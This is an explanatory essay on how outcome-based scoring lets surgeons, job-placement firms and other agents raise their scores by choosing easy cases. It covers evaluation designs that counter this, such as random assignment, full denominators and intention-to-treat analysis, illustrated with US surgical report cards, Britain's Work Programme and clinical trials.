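# Random assignment, full denominators and audits of declined cases: evaluation designs that stop agents from choosing easy cases

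## How a score can reward choosing easy cases

Selection gaming means raising a performance score by changing which cases one handles or counts, without handling any case better. It is possible whenever a government, an insurer or the public judges people by their results and those people have some say over which cases they take. A surgeon's published death rate depends on how ill the patients were before surgery as well as on the surgeon's skill. A firm that earns a fee for each unemployed person it places can earn it more easily by placing someone who lost a job last month than someone who has been out of work for ten years with a bad back.

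An *agent* is any person, organization or system that handles cases and receives a score for them, such as a doctor, hospital, school, job-placement firm or AI system. A *case* is one unit of work with an outcome, such as a patient, pupil, job seeker or task. An agent's *referral pool* is all the cases others send or offer it, including the ones it turns away. *Case mix* is the proportions of easy and hard cases in a set.

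*Creaming*, also called cream-skimming, is accepting the cases most likely to succeed and avoiding the rest. *Parking* is accepting a hard case but giving it little effort. Both words are common in research on welfare-to-work programmes, the services governments buy to move benefit claimants into jobs. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) reproduces one British Work Programme provider's account of meeting clients graded "green" once or twice a week and phoning those graded "red" perhaps once a month. Which practice pays better depends on the contract. In *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, a report on a French job-counselling trial, Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) point out that a large payment for results encourages creaming, while a large payment at enrolment encourages parking.

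### Two agents, one hundred cases each

Suppose two agents each have a referral pool of 100 cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. Agent A takes them all and succeeds with 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Agent B would succeed with 75% and 35%, but it accepts only the easy cases. The score is the *accepted-case rate*, which is successes divided by the cases the agent accepted or completed.

| | Successes on easy cases | Successes on hard cases | Cases in the denominator | Score |
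|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, takes everyone | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 100 | 64% |
| Agent B, takes easy cases only | 45 of 60 | none accepted | 60 | 75% |
| Agent B, if it had to take everyone | 45 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 100 | 59% |

B is five points worse than A on both kinds of case but scores eleven points higher overall, 75 to 64. With A's mix of cases, B would score 59, so its choice of cases adds 16 points.

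B can stay ahead of A without refusing every hard case. If it accepts *k* of them, its expected score is (45 + 0.35*k*) / (60 + *k*), which stays above A's 64% as long as *k* is 22 or less. That is more than half of the hard cases, enough to make B's caseload look mixed to an inspector. A also has an incentive to refuse its hard cases, since doing so would raise its score from 64% to 80%. What happens to the people refused then depends on the *fallback outcome*, meaning the result a declined case gets if someone else handles it, or if no one does.

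An obvious fix is to divide by the number of cases in the referral pool, which gives the *pool rate*. This rate means little without a rule for counting declined cases. If they count as failures, B's pool rate is 45%, far below A's 64% and also below the 59% that B would have reached by attempting them.

### Who gets the case, and who counts it

In the example, an agent influences who handles a case. B could reach a similar score while handling all 100 cases if it had some control over which ones are counted. If it can record the 40 hard ones as "never started", its score is again 45 out of 60. By waiting for the outcomes, B can remove fewer cases. It fails 41 of its 100 cases, and removing 22 of those failures from the record leaves 59 successes out of 78, or 76%.

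Agents do manage their records in this way. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) describes earlier work by Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke on American job-training centres, which could decide when a client officially left the programme and so entered the statistics. In poor years the centres tended to delay the exits of clients who were doing badly, and in good years they let more of those clients out once they felt sure of reaching the target for an award.

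The distinction matters because a rule against one kind of manipulation can still allow the other. Assigning cases by lottery doesn't stop an agent from later marking a client as "never started" to leave the client out of its score. A fixed list of cases to be counted would prevent that, but it wouldn't protect an agent whose neighbours send it their hardest cases.

### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

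Some of the best evidence that agents choose easy cases, and that this can distort a score, comes from surgical report cards. In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared what happened next in these two states with what happened elsewhere in the country, using 1987 to 1994 records of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme.

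Their design relies on a difference between bypass patients and heart-attack patients. Bypass surgery is elective in the vast majority of cases, so a surgeon can decline to operate. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient nearly always stays at the first hospital he or she reaches, so report cards could hardly change who was in the heart-attack group. That group is a rough referral pool for the surgery (about 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year in 1994). Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients already were by their hospital spending and days in hospital in the year before admission.

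After the report cards appeared, the prior illness of bypass patients in the two states fell by 3.7 to 5.3% relative to other states, depending on the measure and the assumed starting date. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients as a whole. Their chance of having a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from 13.1%, and the whole increase went to those who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients got no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, the main alternative procedure. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points more than those of healthier patients; the average rate was roughly 9%.

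One-year mortality among patients who had the operation fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had found similar falls in New York and concluded that the report cards had led to better surgery. But among all heart-attack patients, estimated mortality rose by 0.45 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Dranove and colleagues therefore attributed the fall among surgical patients to a change in who got the operation.

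In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found that the report cards had little effect on decisions.

Some of the movement of patients was probably useful. Heart-attack patients at teaching hospitals became sicker on average, as we would expect if the hardest cases were going to the best hospitals. The data also cover at most the first four years, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for strong ones to expand. The comparison assumes that New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other states. When Dranove and colleagues compared them with only three neighbouring states, they still found that surgery shifted towards healthier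 patients and that sicker ones were harmed, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

### Paying job-placement firms for results

The Dutch evidence is milder. Between 2002 and 2005 the Dutch benefit administration bought services for unemployed and disabled people from private firms. Its older contracts typically paid a firm about half of its fee regardless of the outcome and the other half when the client found work. The newer ones paid only if the client found work. They covered almost no participants in 2002 and more than half by 2005, but were never used for some types of client. This staggered change let Koning and Heinrich compare trends across groups of clients, 243,830 people in all.

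Firms bid for a contract without knowing which clients they would get, but they could later send back those they thought unsuitable. They sent back only 1 to 3%. Paying firms entirely by results raised that share by 0.57 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect was clearer where a failure would hurt the firm most. It was about 1.2 points in groups of fewer than 50 clients and 1.4 points among disabled clients, but close to zero among the unemployed.

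More selection may have happened among clients who never started even though no firm had sent them back. Their share rose by about 2.3 percentage points under full results pay, though the evidence for this is weak, and by 5.5 points among disabled clients. Some of these people had found a job in the meantime. But Koning and Heinrich think it quite possible that firms also favoured easier clients in subtler ways, since a firm can discourage a client and then record a personal decision not to take part.

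None of this changed the results much. Job placements rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 34%, and the estimate was nearly the same whether or not Koning and Heinrich controlled for who had dropped out beforehand. So creaming doesn't seem to explain the gain. But the gain came entirely from jobs lasting six to twelve months, and disabled clients saw no significant rise in placements overall.

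Parking is harder to detect because nobody recorded how much effort each client received. Koning and Heinrich reasoned that if firms concentrate on their easiest clients, those who do find work should find it faster. They saw no clear sign of this in the full sample. But disabled clients who found jobs took roughly a sixth less time to do so under full results pay, which is consistent with firms helping the most employable of them and leaving the others to wait.

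The Dutch firms did little creaming even though their whole income depended on placements, probably partly because they knew that sending back many clients would damage their chances of another contract. The benefit administration could see how many clients each firm sent back, whereas New York's published death rates didn't show when a surgeon had turned down a patient. The Dutch firms also had only a few weeks between receiving a group and starting work with it, which gave them little time to find out who would be difficult.

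*Performance Pay for Private Program Providers and Impact on Participants* (Hernæs, 2025) reports more recent evidence from a randomised trial in Norway. Between 2018 and 2021 a computer randomly assigned 4,898 jobseekers either to firms that billed by the hour or to firms that earned 80% of their fee only if the client got a job and kept it. Hernæs compared everyone by original assignment, including those who never started, so a firm could not improve its group's result by losing clients. After a year 47% of the hourly-pay group had earnings from work, and the results-pay group differed by less than half a percentage point. Hernæs writes in the abstract that the trial rules out employment effects larger than one point in either direction, but the standard error in the results table is 1.6 points, which supports a margin of about three points. Results pay appeared to cost around €1,600 less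 per person, though the cost figures are uncertain.

There were some hints of selection among participants. The share of people who started their programme was about 5 percentage points lower under results pay. People with reduced work capacity were slightly more likely than others to start under hourly pay and less likely under results pay, perhaps because the firm's bonus required a job of at least half-time hours. Caseworkers may have done some of that sorting. People with more work experience were more likely to start under hourly pay, but experience mattered less under results pay, which is the opposite of what creaming would produce. Once in the programme, clients of results-pay firms left faster during the first six months, but after that more of them stayed on. That could be creaming followed by parking, or patient long-term help, and Hernæs doesn't claim to know which.

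Selection, then, is real, but its size varies a good deal with how freely agents can refuse and what refusing costs them.

### Why not just adjust for difficulty?

The usual alternative is statistical risk adjustment, in which an analyst predicts each case's chance of success from its recorded characteristics and compares the agent's results with that prediction. If the records in the example marked each case as easy or hard, the analyst could compare B's 75% with A's 80% on the same kind of case, and the illusion would disappear.

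Even when a score is adjusted for risk, an agent can choose easy cases if it sees details that the data leave out. New York and Pennsylvania adjusted surgeons' death rates for risk, but surgeons still selected their patients. A database may show that a patient has diabetes, while the surgeon can see how far it has progressed. Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why selection can persist even without this advantage. If good and bad surgeons' results differ most for the sickest patients, a bad surgeon can hide by operating on healthy patients, who do well with any surgeon. And because results for very sick patients are less predictable, a surgeon who fears one disastrous year in the rankings will avoid them even if the adjustment is right on average.

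Adjustment can also redirect selection instead of ending it. In 2004 Medicare began to adjust its payments to private health plans for more than seventy recorded conditions. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a healthy person who costs 5, a cancer patient in remission who costs 6 and a cancer patient on chemotherapy who costs 13. With a flat payment of 8, the healthy person is the most profitable. With adjusted payments, a plan receives 9.5 for anyone with cancer, and the patient in remission becomes the most profitable. Consistent with this example, they found that plans enrolled people with higher risk scores but lower costs than those scores implied. They found no evidence that overpayment fell.

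In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that payments to private plans will still be roughly 11% higher in 2026 because the plans enrol people who cost less than their risk scores predict. This doesn't prove that plans pick these members on purpose, and MedPAC says the available data often don't allow it to separate the causes.

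Four other designs act directly on how cases are chosen and counted. Random assignment gives cases to agents by lottery, so agents that draw enough cases from the same pool end up with a similar case mix. A full denominator includes every case in the referral pool, even those the agent declined or later lost, so the agent cannot shrink it. In an audit of declined cases, an outside reviewer checks a sample of refusals to see whether the agent had good grounds. A penalty for refusals lowers the score each time the agent declines a case, so the agent can no longer turn away a hard one without losing points.

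## Assigning cases to agents at random

Under random assignment, someone other than the agents pools the cases and assigns each one to an agent by lottery. If agents A and B from the earlier example split a pool of 120 easy and 80 hard cases evenly this way, each would get 60 easy and 40 hard cases on average. B's expected score would then be 59%, below A's 64%.

Unlike risk adjustment, random assignment works even when nobody has recorded what makes a case hard. For example, assignment doesn't depend on how discouraged a job seeker is, so every agent can expect the same share of discouraged clients.

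The balance holds only on average. In a single draw of 100 cases from that pool, A would get between 37 and 43 hard ones about two-thirds of the time. Each hard case that replaces an easy one lowers A's expected score by 0.4 points, so four extra would lower it by 1.6. If each agent got 10,000 cases, the share of hard cases would typically differ from 40% by about a third of a percentage point.

The agents also have to draw cases from the same pool and accept the ones they draw, and the evaluator has to keep counting cases that leave after assignment.

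### Comparing agents, not programmes

In many trials of public services, a lottery decides whether a person gets the service at all. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ran a later job-support scheme as a randomised controlled trial of this kind from 2018 to March 2020, according to its *Work and Health Programme evaluation*. A trial with an untreated group shows what a programme adds, but not which of the firms delivering it is best, because those firms may have had quite different clients.

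A lottery between agents shows which agents did better than others, but not whether any of them did much good, because everyone gets help from somebody. Other lotteries measure different things. The Norwegian trial that Hernæs analysed compared two ways of paying firms, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect of AI tools by randomly choosing the tasks on which software developers could use them.

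### Britain's Work Programme

From June 2011 DWP sent long-term benefit claimants to 18 private, public and voluntary organisations and paid them mainly for getting people into lasting work. It divided Great Britain into 18 areas, with two competing providers in 14 of them and three in the other four. It assigned each claimant at random to one of the local providers, which kept responsibility for that person for two years. DWP split the claimants in each of nine "payment groups" equally between the local providers. A person's group depended mostly on the benefit they claimed. The two main benefits were Jobseeker's Allowance, for unemployed people looking for work, and Employment and Support Allowance, for people with an illness or disability.

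Richard Dorsett and Paolo Lucchino compared the providers in DWP's *The Work Programme* (2016), using records of 1.65 million people referred by September 2014 under 40 contracts. Scotland's two providers received 80,419 and 79,474 people, and the two in the smallest area, around Gloucestershire and Wiltshire, received 22,104 and 22,008. Judged by these totals alone, the assignment looks random and orderly.

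The DWP evaluators checked whether the providers had similar clients by comparing 45 traits, including age, disability, ethnicity, qualifications and previous occupation. At a 10% significance threshold, they would have expected four or five traits to differ by chance, but 14 did. The size of the sample can't explain this by itself, because a perfect lottery would produce significant differences in about 10% of tests however many people took part. The evaluators point out that the tests may not be independent. Correlated traits wouldn't raise the expected number of significant differences, but they would make a count as high as 14 less surprising. The assignment may also have departed slightly from a pure lottery.

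Either way, the differences were small. The share of lone parents typically differed by 0.3 percentage points between two providers in the same area. The largest typical gap was 0.6 points, in the share of people with no qualifications. If people without qualifications were 20 points less likely to find a job, a 0.6-point difference in their share would change a provider's result by 0.12 points.

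The gaps in outcomes were larger, averaging 1 to 2 percentage points, and most were statistically significant. Gamage and Martins (2018), in *Evaluating Public-Private Partnerships in Employment Services*, put the share of participants who had reached a sustained job by their 24th month at about 21%, so a gap of two points would mean roughly a tenth more people in work.

It helped that some of the outcomes came from tax and benefit records, because a lottery evens out clients but not how carefully providers do their paperwork. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) cites a DWP estimate that providers had failed to claim about 26,000 job outcomes, equal to 9% of the recorded total. In a comparison based only on claims, a provider could therefore look better at getting people into work when it was only better at claiming. Gaps in the tax records matter less, since the lottery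 should spread them evenly across providers.

Comparing providers' results can show which did better without showing why. Dorsett and Lucchino looked for links between results and the way providers worked, and found that providers with more frequent client contact tended to have better employment outcomes. But the amount of contact was not randomly assigned, so these providers may have differed in other ways too. There were also only 40 contracts to compare, and most of the variation in performance remained unexplained.

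### A winner in every area

A provider can outperform its neighbour and still perform badly, so DWP also needed an absolute benchmark. DWP's *Work Programme Provider Guidance* (2014) describes a minimum level for the larger payment groups, set 10% above the number of people expected to find work without the programme. This number was estimated from historical data, and the estimates could be badly wrong. For new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, the minimum was originally 22%, which DWP later accepted was too high. By December 2014 it was 13.2% for those whom officials expected to be fit for work soonest. According to the National Audit Office, 11% of the new claimants who had completed the programme had achieved a job outcome, which was half the original minimum but not far short of the later one.

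A separate study, DWP's *The Work Programme* (2020), evaluated the programme as a whole. The Cabinet Office's *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020* lists the study's method as matching, in which researchers compare participants with similar people who didn't take part. It reports that participants spent 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits and that each £1 spent returned £3.21. With matching, participants and non-participants may still differ in ways the records don't show, a weakness the lottery avoided.

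Similar results across providers are also hard to interpret. Using data on about two million participants, Gamage and Martins estimated that the best and worst providers nationally were less than 3 points apart, after allowing for region, payment group and timing. The best and worst payment groups were 17.2 points apart. Perhaps the providers all did much the same thing, or quickly copied each other's good ideas. They often used subcontractors, which would have helped ideas spread.

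Two rivals who meet in several areas could agree not to compete hard. Gamage and Martins looked for signs of this. If providers had secretly agreed to divide the market, a winner would have little reason to beat the loser by more than 10%, which Gamage and Martins took to be the margin for a reward. The better providers' results were about 23% above those of the weaker ones, which doesn't fit that form of collusion, but the test can't rule out other forms.

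### Sending more cases to the better provider

Providers that performed well could receive a larger share of future clients. Under DWP's *Work Programme Provider Guidance* (2017), officials reviewed each area once a year, one payment group at a time. If the best provider led the worst by at least 10 percentage points on DWP's contractual performance measure and met certain quality standards, officials could shift five percentage points of that group's new referrals from the worst provider to the best. In an area with three providers, the middle one kept its share. Clients already on the programme stayed with their provider.

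DWP's *Work Programme providers* records that DWP shifted referrals in 10 of the 18 areas in August 2013. Young jobseekers were among the groups affected in all ten. New claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, who are much harder to place, were affected only in West Yorkshire. DWP's *Work Programme adjustment of referrals* (2015) lists further rounds, the last in September 2016. The 10-point margin isn't comparable with the 1-to-2-point gaps in the evaluation, because the contractual measure covered one performance year rather than following a fixed group of people from the day of referral.

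If a lottery gives one provider 55% of young jobseekers and the other 45%, chance still decides who goes where, so the two providers' young jobseekers should be alike on average. But comparing the providers' overall success rates is no longer fair if their shares of other client groups are different. Suppose an area has 1,000 clients from an easy group, 40% of whom will find work with either provider, and 1,000 from a hard group, 10% of whom will. With equal shares of both groups, each provider has a success rate of 25%. If the first provider instead gets 55% of the easy group and half of the hard one, its rate is 25.7% and the other's is 24.2%.

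That 1.5-point gap is as large as the real differences between Work Programme providers, even though the providers here are equally skilled. A scorer who used the overall rate would also reward the first provider again for the extra easy clients it received as its previous reward. DWP avoided this by judging each payment group separately. A researcher has to do the same, and compare only people referred in the same period, when the shares were constant. Gamage and Martins worried that the shifts in shares might have disturbed the lottery, so they repeated their analysis on the period before the first shift and found fairly similar results.

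### Parking after the draw

Work Programme providers could rarely turn clients away. They had to start working with each person within 15 working days of referral, and fewer than 2% of people never formally started, typically because they had already stopped claiming benefit. However, providers could still neglect the difficult clients they had to accept.

The payment groups were DWP's main defence against this. A provider could earn a total of up to £3,810 for a young jobseeker and £13,720 for someone who had moved from an older incapacity benefit. But higher payments protect people who are hard to place only if those people are in the higher-paid groups. Carter and Whitworth tested this on 528 people from a national household survey whose circumstances matched four of the nine groups, which together covered about 90% of referrals. They found that a person's payment group was practically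 no help in predicting whether he or she would find lasting work.

A statistical model that used more personal characteristics did better. About 37% of the tenth of people it ranked most employable found lasting work, compared with fewer than 2% of the bottom tenth. The maximum fee for a first job outcome was £1,200 in all four payment groups, so a provider could expect about £440 from a person in the top tenth and less than £24 from one in the bottom tenth, before any later payments for keeping the job. People in the bottom tenth would probably also cost more to help. Nearly all the variation was within the payment groups, so a provider could concentrate on the best prospects in each.

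These figures describe incentives, and they come from a small sample, with about 50 people in each tenth. Carter and Whitworth didn't observe what providers did. For evidence of behaviour they cite interviews and the first phase of the official evaluation, which concluded that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime".

Providers also planned to spend less on people who were harder to place. The National Audit Office examined estimates for 20 contracts and found that providers had bid on the basis of spending £1,360 on each new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance, but later expected to spend £630. They expected to spend £870 on each person in the largest group of jobseekers, who were easier to place. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, which produced *Work programme*, said that the different payments had not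 stopped contractors from parking harder-to-help people.

Providers told the auditors that low success rates had reduced the income they actually received for this group, and that group sessions or less frequent contact could suit people who were further from being able to work. Lower spending therefore doesn't prove neglect in any one case. DWP's own check was even weaker evidence. In a monthly sample of 1,000 files, 46% of participants had had no contact with their provider for two months, but the sample included people who had already left the programme, and officials didn't break the figures down by payment group.

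Under random assignment, parking a client does work against the provider if the score covers everyone assigned, because the neglected client stays in the denominator and probably counts as a failure. A provider may still do it because the same money produces more successes when spent on other clients. The overall success rate can then accurately reflect the jobs found, even though the programme fails in its other aim of narrowing the gap between easy and hard clients.

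Comparing providers' results within the harder groups helps detect parking, since a provider that parks its disabled clients should do worse with them than a neighbour that doesn't. This comparison can't reveal parking if every provider does it, so detecting it then requires direct evidence of the service people received or a comparison with people outside the programme.

### Odd and even patients

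A hospital for US military veterans provides a cleaner comparison, because the competing agents worked in the same building. Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to physician human capital*, studied nearly 30,000 patients and more than 72,000 hospital stays between 1993 and 2006. Doctors from two medical schools staffed the hospital, one among the best in the country and the other ranked much lower. Patients whose social security number ended in an odd digit went to the higher-ranked school's teams, and the rest went to the other school's. Both used the same nurses, laboratories and consulting specialists.

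The last digit of a social security number has nothing to do with health, so it works much like a lottery. The average age was 63.0 in one group and 62.8 in the other. Doyle and colleagues compared about thirty traits and found only one significant difference at the 5% level, a small one in how many people in the patients' neighbourhoods had attended some college. The digit also determined which team treated patients who came back, so a team couldn't pass a difficult patient to its rival at the next admission.

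Stays under the lower-ranked school's teams were roughly 10% longer and more expensive, and up to 25% more expensive for serious conditions. The extra cost arose largely because these teams ordered more diagnostic tests and took longer to order them. When Doyle and colleagues plotted average costs by final digit, costs rose at each even digit and fell at each odd one. Differences between patients are very unlikely to have produced this pattern.

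Patients' health outcomes were similar for the two teams. About 24% of patients died within a year, and the rate was 0.7 percentage points lower for the lower-ranked school's team, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Readmissions were also about the same. Random assignment made the comparison fair, but the result still depended on which outcome an evaluator chose, because one team clearly won on cost and neither did on deaths.

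The study also compared whole teams. The lower-ranked school had two first-year doctors on each team and the other school had one, so the results can't isolate the skill of individual doctors. The study covered only one hospital, although thousands of doctors passed through it.

### Specialists and strata

The hospital did not randomise every patient. One school's team took all the neurology patients, and a single senior doctor ran the medical intensive care unit for both schools. Doyle and colleagues left neurology patients out of their main comparison.

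These exceptions reflect a serious objection to random assignment, that it can send people to the wrong specialist. Suppose one agent succeeds with 70% of back injuries and 50% of depression cases, and another has the opposite strengths. If each handles its own speciality, 70% of all cases succeed, but if a lottery splits both kinds evenly, only 60% do, and the agents get identical scores. In the report-card study by Dranove and colleagues, a lottery would also have stopped some patients from moving to teaching hospitals that were probably better equipped for the sickest.

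One answer is to randomise within strata, meaning groups of similar cases. The organiser sorts the cases by type, then draws lots only among the agents qualified to handle each type. The Work Programme did something similar when it balanced referrals within payment groups, although every provider had to serve every group. Reporting results by stratum would also show the different strengths of the two agents in the example, which are not visible in their overall scores.

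Strata also have drawbacks. If only one agent is qualified for a type of case, as with neurology in the veterans' hospital, there is no other agent to compare it with. The more finely the organiser divides the pool, the fewer cases each stratum contains. Whoever sorts the cases also has some influence over the result. For example, a team that wanted to avoid a difficult patient could try to have the case classified as neurological.

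Another option is to send most cases to the apparent specialist, randomise the rest, and score agents only on the randomised cases. In the example, randomising a fifth of cases would reduce overall success from 70% to 68%, while randomising all of them would reduce it to 60%. Agents must not know which cases are randomised, or they will save their best work for those cases.

### Clients' choices and gaming before the draw

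Random assignment also overrides the client's choice of provider. Carter and Whitworth list letting clients choose or switch providers among the ways governments have tried to prevent creaming and parking. A client who gets on badly with an adviser may have a good reason to leave, and the fear of losing clients can keep a provider attentive.

An organiser could let people with a firm preference choose and draw lots for everyone else. That would be kinder, but the comparison would cover only people without a firm preference. Agents could also gain a new way to select cases, by persuading difficult clients to say they prefer a competitor. Patients at the veterans' hospital couldn't pick a team, but they could go elsewhere, especially after turning 65, when Medicare would pay for treatment at other hospitals. Doyle and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two teams in the share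 of patients who stopped coming at that age.

Selection can also begin before cases are assigned. If cases go to agents strictly in turn, a clerk who knows that the next one is for agent A can hold back a difficult patient until it is B's turn. Assigning patients by odd or even social security number prevents this, but anyone who knows the rule can predict which team will get a patient. A doctor might then be more willing to admit a borderline patient who would go to the other team. The lower-ranked school's teams handled 50.3% of all stays, a difference from an even split that was on the edge of statistical significance, but they handled 50.02% of patients' first stays, so there was no sign of sorting when patients first arrived.

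It is safest to register each case before randomly assigning it, and to have someone other than the agents do both. Under DWP's *Work Programme Provider Guidance* (2017), anyone who wanted to join the programme had to go through Jobcentre Plus, the public employment service, so that it could divide referrals according to each provider's share. Otherwise a provider could have recruited promising clients directly and added them to its total.

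If officials keep the people who are hardest to help out of the pool, all the local providers have an easier caseload. The comparison between providers remains fair, but the people left out get no help from any of them.

### Checking adjusted scores against a lottery

Where a permanent lottery is impractical, a temporary one can show whether risk adjustment is good enough. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger did this with schoolteachers in Los Angeles in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008). They first estimated each teacher's effect using test scores from earlier years, when schools had assigned pupils in the usual way. Then, in 78 pairs of classrooms, a lottery decided which of two teachers in the same school and grade got which class. If the earlier estimates had merely reflected easier pupils, the advantage of the teacher with the higher estimate should have shrunk or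 vanished.

On average, estimates that adjusted for pupils' previous test scores predicted the differences under random assignment without bias. This supports adjustment, at least where the records include an earlier measurement of the same outcome. Hospitals rarely have anything as good, since outcomes such as death have no earlier measurement for the same patient. The experiment compared teachers within schools, so it can't establish that adjusted scores are equally fair for comparing a school in a rich district with one in a poor district.

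Kane and Staiger also found that about half of a teacher's effect on scores faded in each of the next two years. An agent that scores best under random assignment in June may have a much smaller lead by the following summer, so its score depends partly on when it is measured.

### How many cases a fair comparison needs

Random assignment removes bias in who gets which cases, but it leaves luck. The number of cases each agent needs follows from a standard formula. If *p* is the average success rate and *d* is the true gap between two agents, an evaluator who uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about

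*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

cases per agent. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, known as statistical power. With success at 50% and a gap of 2 points, this is 3.92 / 0.0004, or 9,800. Because the gap enters as a square, halving it quadruples the number.

| True gap between two agents | Cases per agent, success near 50% | Cases per agent, success near 20% |
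|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 | about 250 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 1,000 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 | about 6,300 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 | about 25,100 |

The true gap between agents A and B is five points, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,490 cases each. With 100 cases each, the evaluator would find a significant difference about one time in nine, and B, the worse agent, would come out ahead almost a quarter of the time. A single year of random assignment among individual surgeons or small job-placement firms could easily lead an evaluator to reward the worse performer.

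Adjustment can also reduce noise. If the evaluator knows which cases are easy and which are hard, and compares A and B within each kind, the number of cases needed falls from about 1,490 to about 1,240. Pooling several years of cases helps more, but the staff may change over that time. Comparisons of school classes need more pupils than the formula gives, because one disruptive child or a noisy test day affects everyone in the room, so thirty pupils in one class provide less information than thirty separate cases.

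Every Work Programme contract had at least 22,000 referrals, enough to compare providers on all their clients. A comparison would have been much less informative for the people most at risk of parking, new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance. They made up about 7% of referrals, or around 1,500 per provider in the smallest area. At a success rate of 11%, one provider would have had to beat the other by more than three percentage points, or nearly a third more people in work, for an evaluator to detect the difference reliably.

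## Scoring every assigned case: the intention-to-treat rule

A lottery makes two agents' caseloads alike on the day of assignment. The caseloads then diverge as some people never turn up, others drop out, and an agent may send a few elsewhere. An evaluator who scores each agent only on the cases that remain loses the benefit of the lottery, because the cases that left were not a random selection.

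Clinical trials have the same problem and a standard rule for it. *Intention-to-treat* analysis compares people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. The EQUATOR Network's *21b. Definition of who is included in each analysis*, part of a guideline on reporting trials, sets two conditions: researchers include everyone they randomised, and they keep each person in their original group. ICH, the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, also expects researchers to keep following people whether or not they comply with the treatment, including those who stop taking the drug.

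The idea goes back at least to Joseph Bell's 1941 report on a whooping cough vaccine, which Curt Furberg quotes in *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (James Lind Library, 2009). Families could refuse the vaccine or get another one elsewhere, and Bell saw no way to remove the refusers without spoiling the random selection. The unvaccinated group also contained families who would have refused, but Bell could not identify them because nobody had offered them the vaccine. He therefore compared the two original groups in full.

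### Patients who took their placebo

The best-known warning against dropping people from an analysis comes from the Coronary Drug Project, which between 1966 and 1969 enrolled 8,341 men who had already had a heart attack. It tested several drugs against a placebo. One of them was clofibrate, which alters blood fat levels. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of the men in both the clofibrate and placebo groups took less than 80% of their pills. In 1980 the project's researchers compared these men with those who had taken more.

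| Deaths within five years | Took at least 80% of pills | Took less than 80% | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 20.9% |

Furberg gives lower overall rates of 18.2% and 19.4%, which match the averages of the two subgroups. The comparison by pill-taking probably left out some men, perhaps because they died early.

Men who took their pills properly had a lower death rate than those who didn't, by almost ten percentage points in the clofibrate group and 13 points in the placebo group. A dummy pill can't have caused the placebo gap, so the clofibrate gap doesn't show that the drug prevents deaths. The men who took their pills must have differed from the rest in some other way. Perhaps they also looked after themselves better, or perhaps the others stopped because they were already getting sicker.

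The records from the start of the trial didn't capture this difference. When the researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics that help to predict death, the gap barely changed. Every man had also taken at least 80% of his placebo pills in a two-month trial run, so even an early test of reliability hadn't screened out the poor pill-takers. A later aspirin trial found a similar gap in its placebo group, where 5.1% of the patients who took their pills well died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't.

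If the researchers had dropped patients who didn't take their pills reliably from the clofibrate group only, they would have compared death rates of 15.0% and 20.9% and credited an ineffective drug with saving about six lives in every hundred. We would make the same mistake in the earlier example if we scored agent B only on the cases it accepts but agent A on every case.

Better data can reduce this bias. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, re-analysed the placebo group using information that clinics collected at four-monthly visits after the trial began, such as new illnesses and other medication. The estimated gap in deaths between good and poor pill-takers shrank to between −0.7 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The margins of error are wide, about 12 points either way for the main estimate, but the result weakens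 the old claim that nobody can adjust for who sticks with a treatment.

That kind of repair is harder when the purpose is to score an agent. In the trial, clinic staff recorded the patients' health and had no stake in how the placebo group did. In a job-placement programme, most information about a client after assignment comes from the agent's own notes, and an agent that expects to lose a client can first describe that client as a poor prospect.

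### From treatments to agents

Under the intention-to-treat rule, the assigned agent is responsible for the case's outcome even if it declines the case, transfers it or loses contact. The evaluator checks the outcome at a fixed time after assignment, say twelve months. Counting from the first meeting or the end of the service would let the agent influence the date.

Suppose agent B's 40 declined cases go to a fallback service that succeeds with 30% of them. B gets 45 successes from its easy cases and the fallback service adds 12, so B's intention-to-treat score is 57%. Its accepted-case rate was 75%. B now ranks below A's 64%, and also slightly below the 59% it would have reached by attempting every case itself. Refusing the hard cases has cost it two points, because the fallback service does five points worse than B on 40% of the pool. (If the fallback service were better than B at hard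 cases, B would gain by refusing them.)

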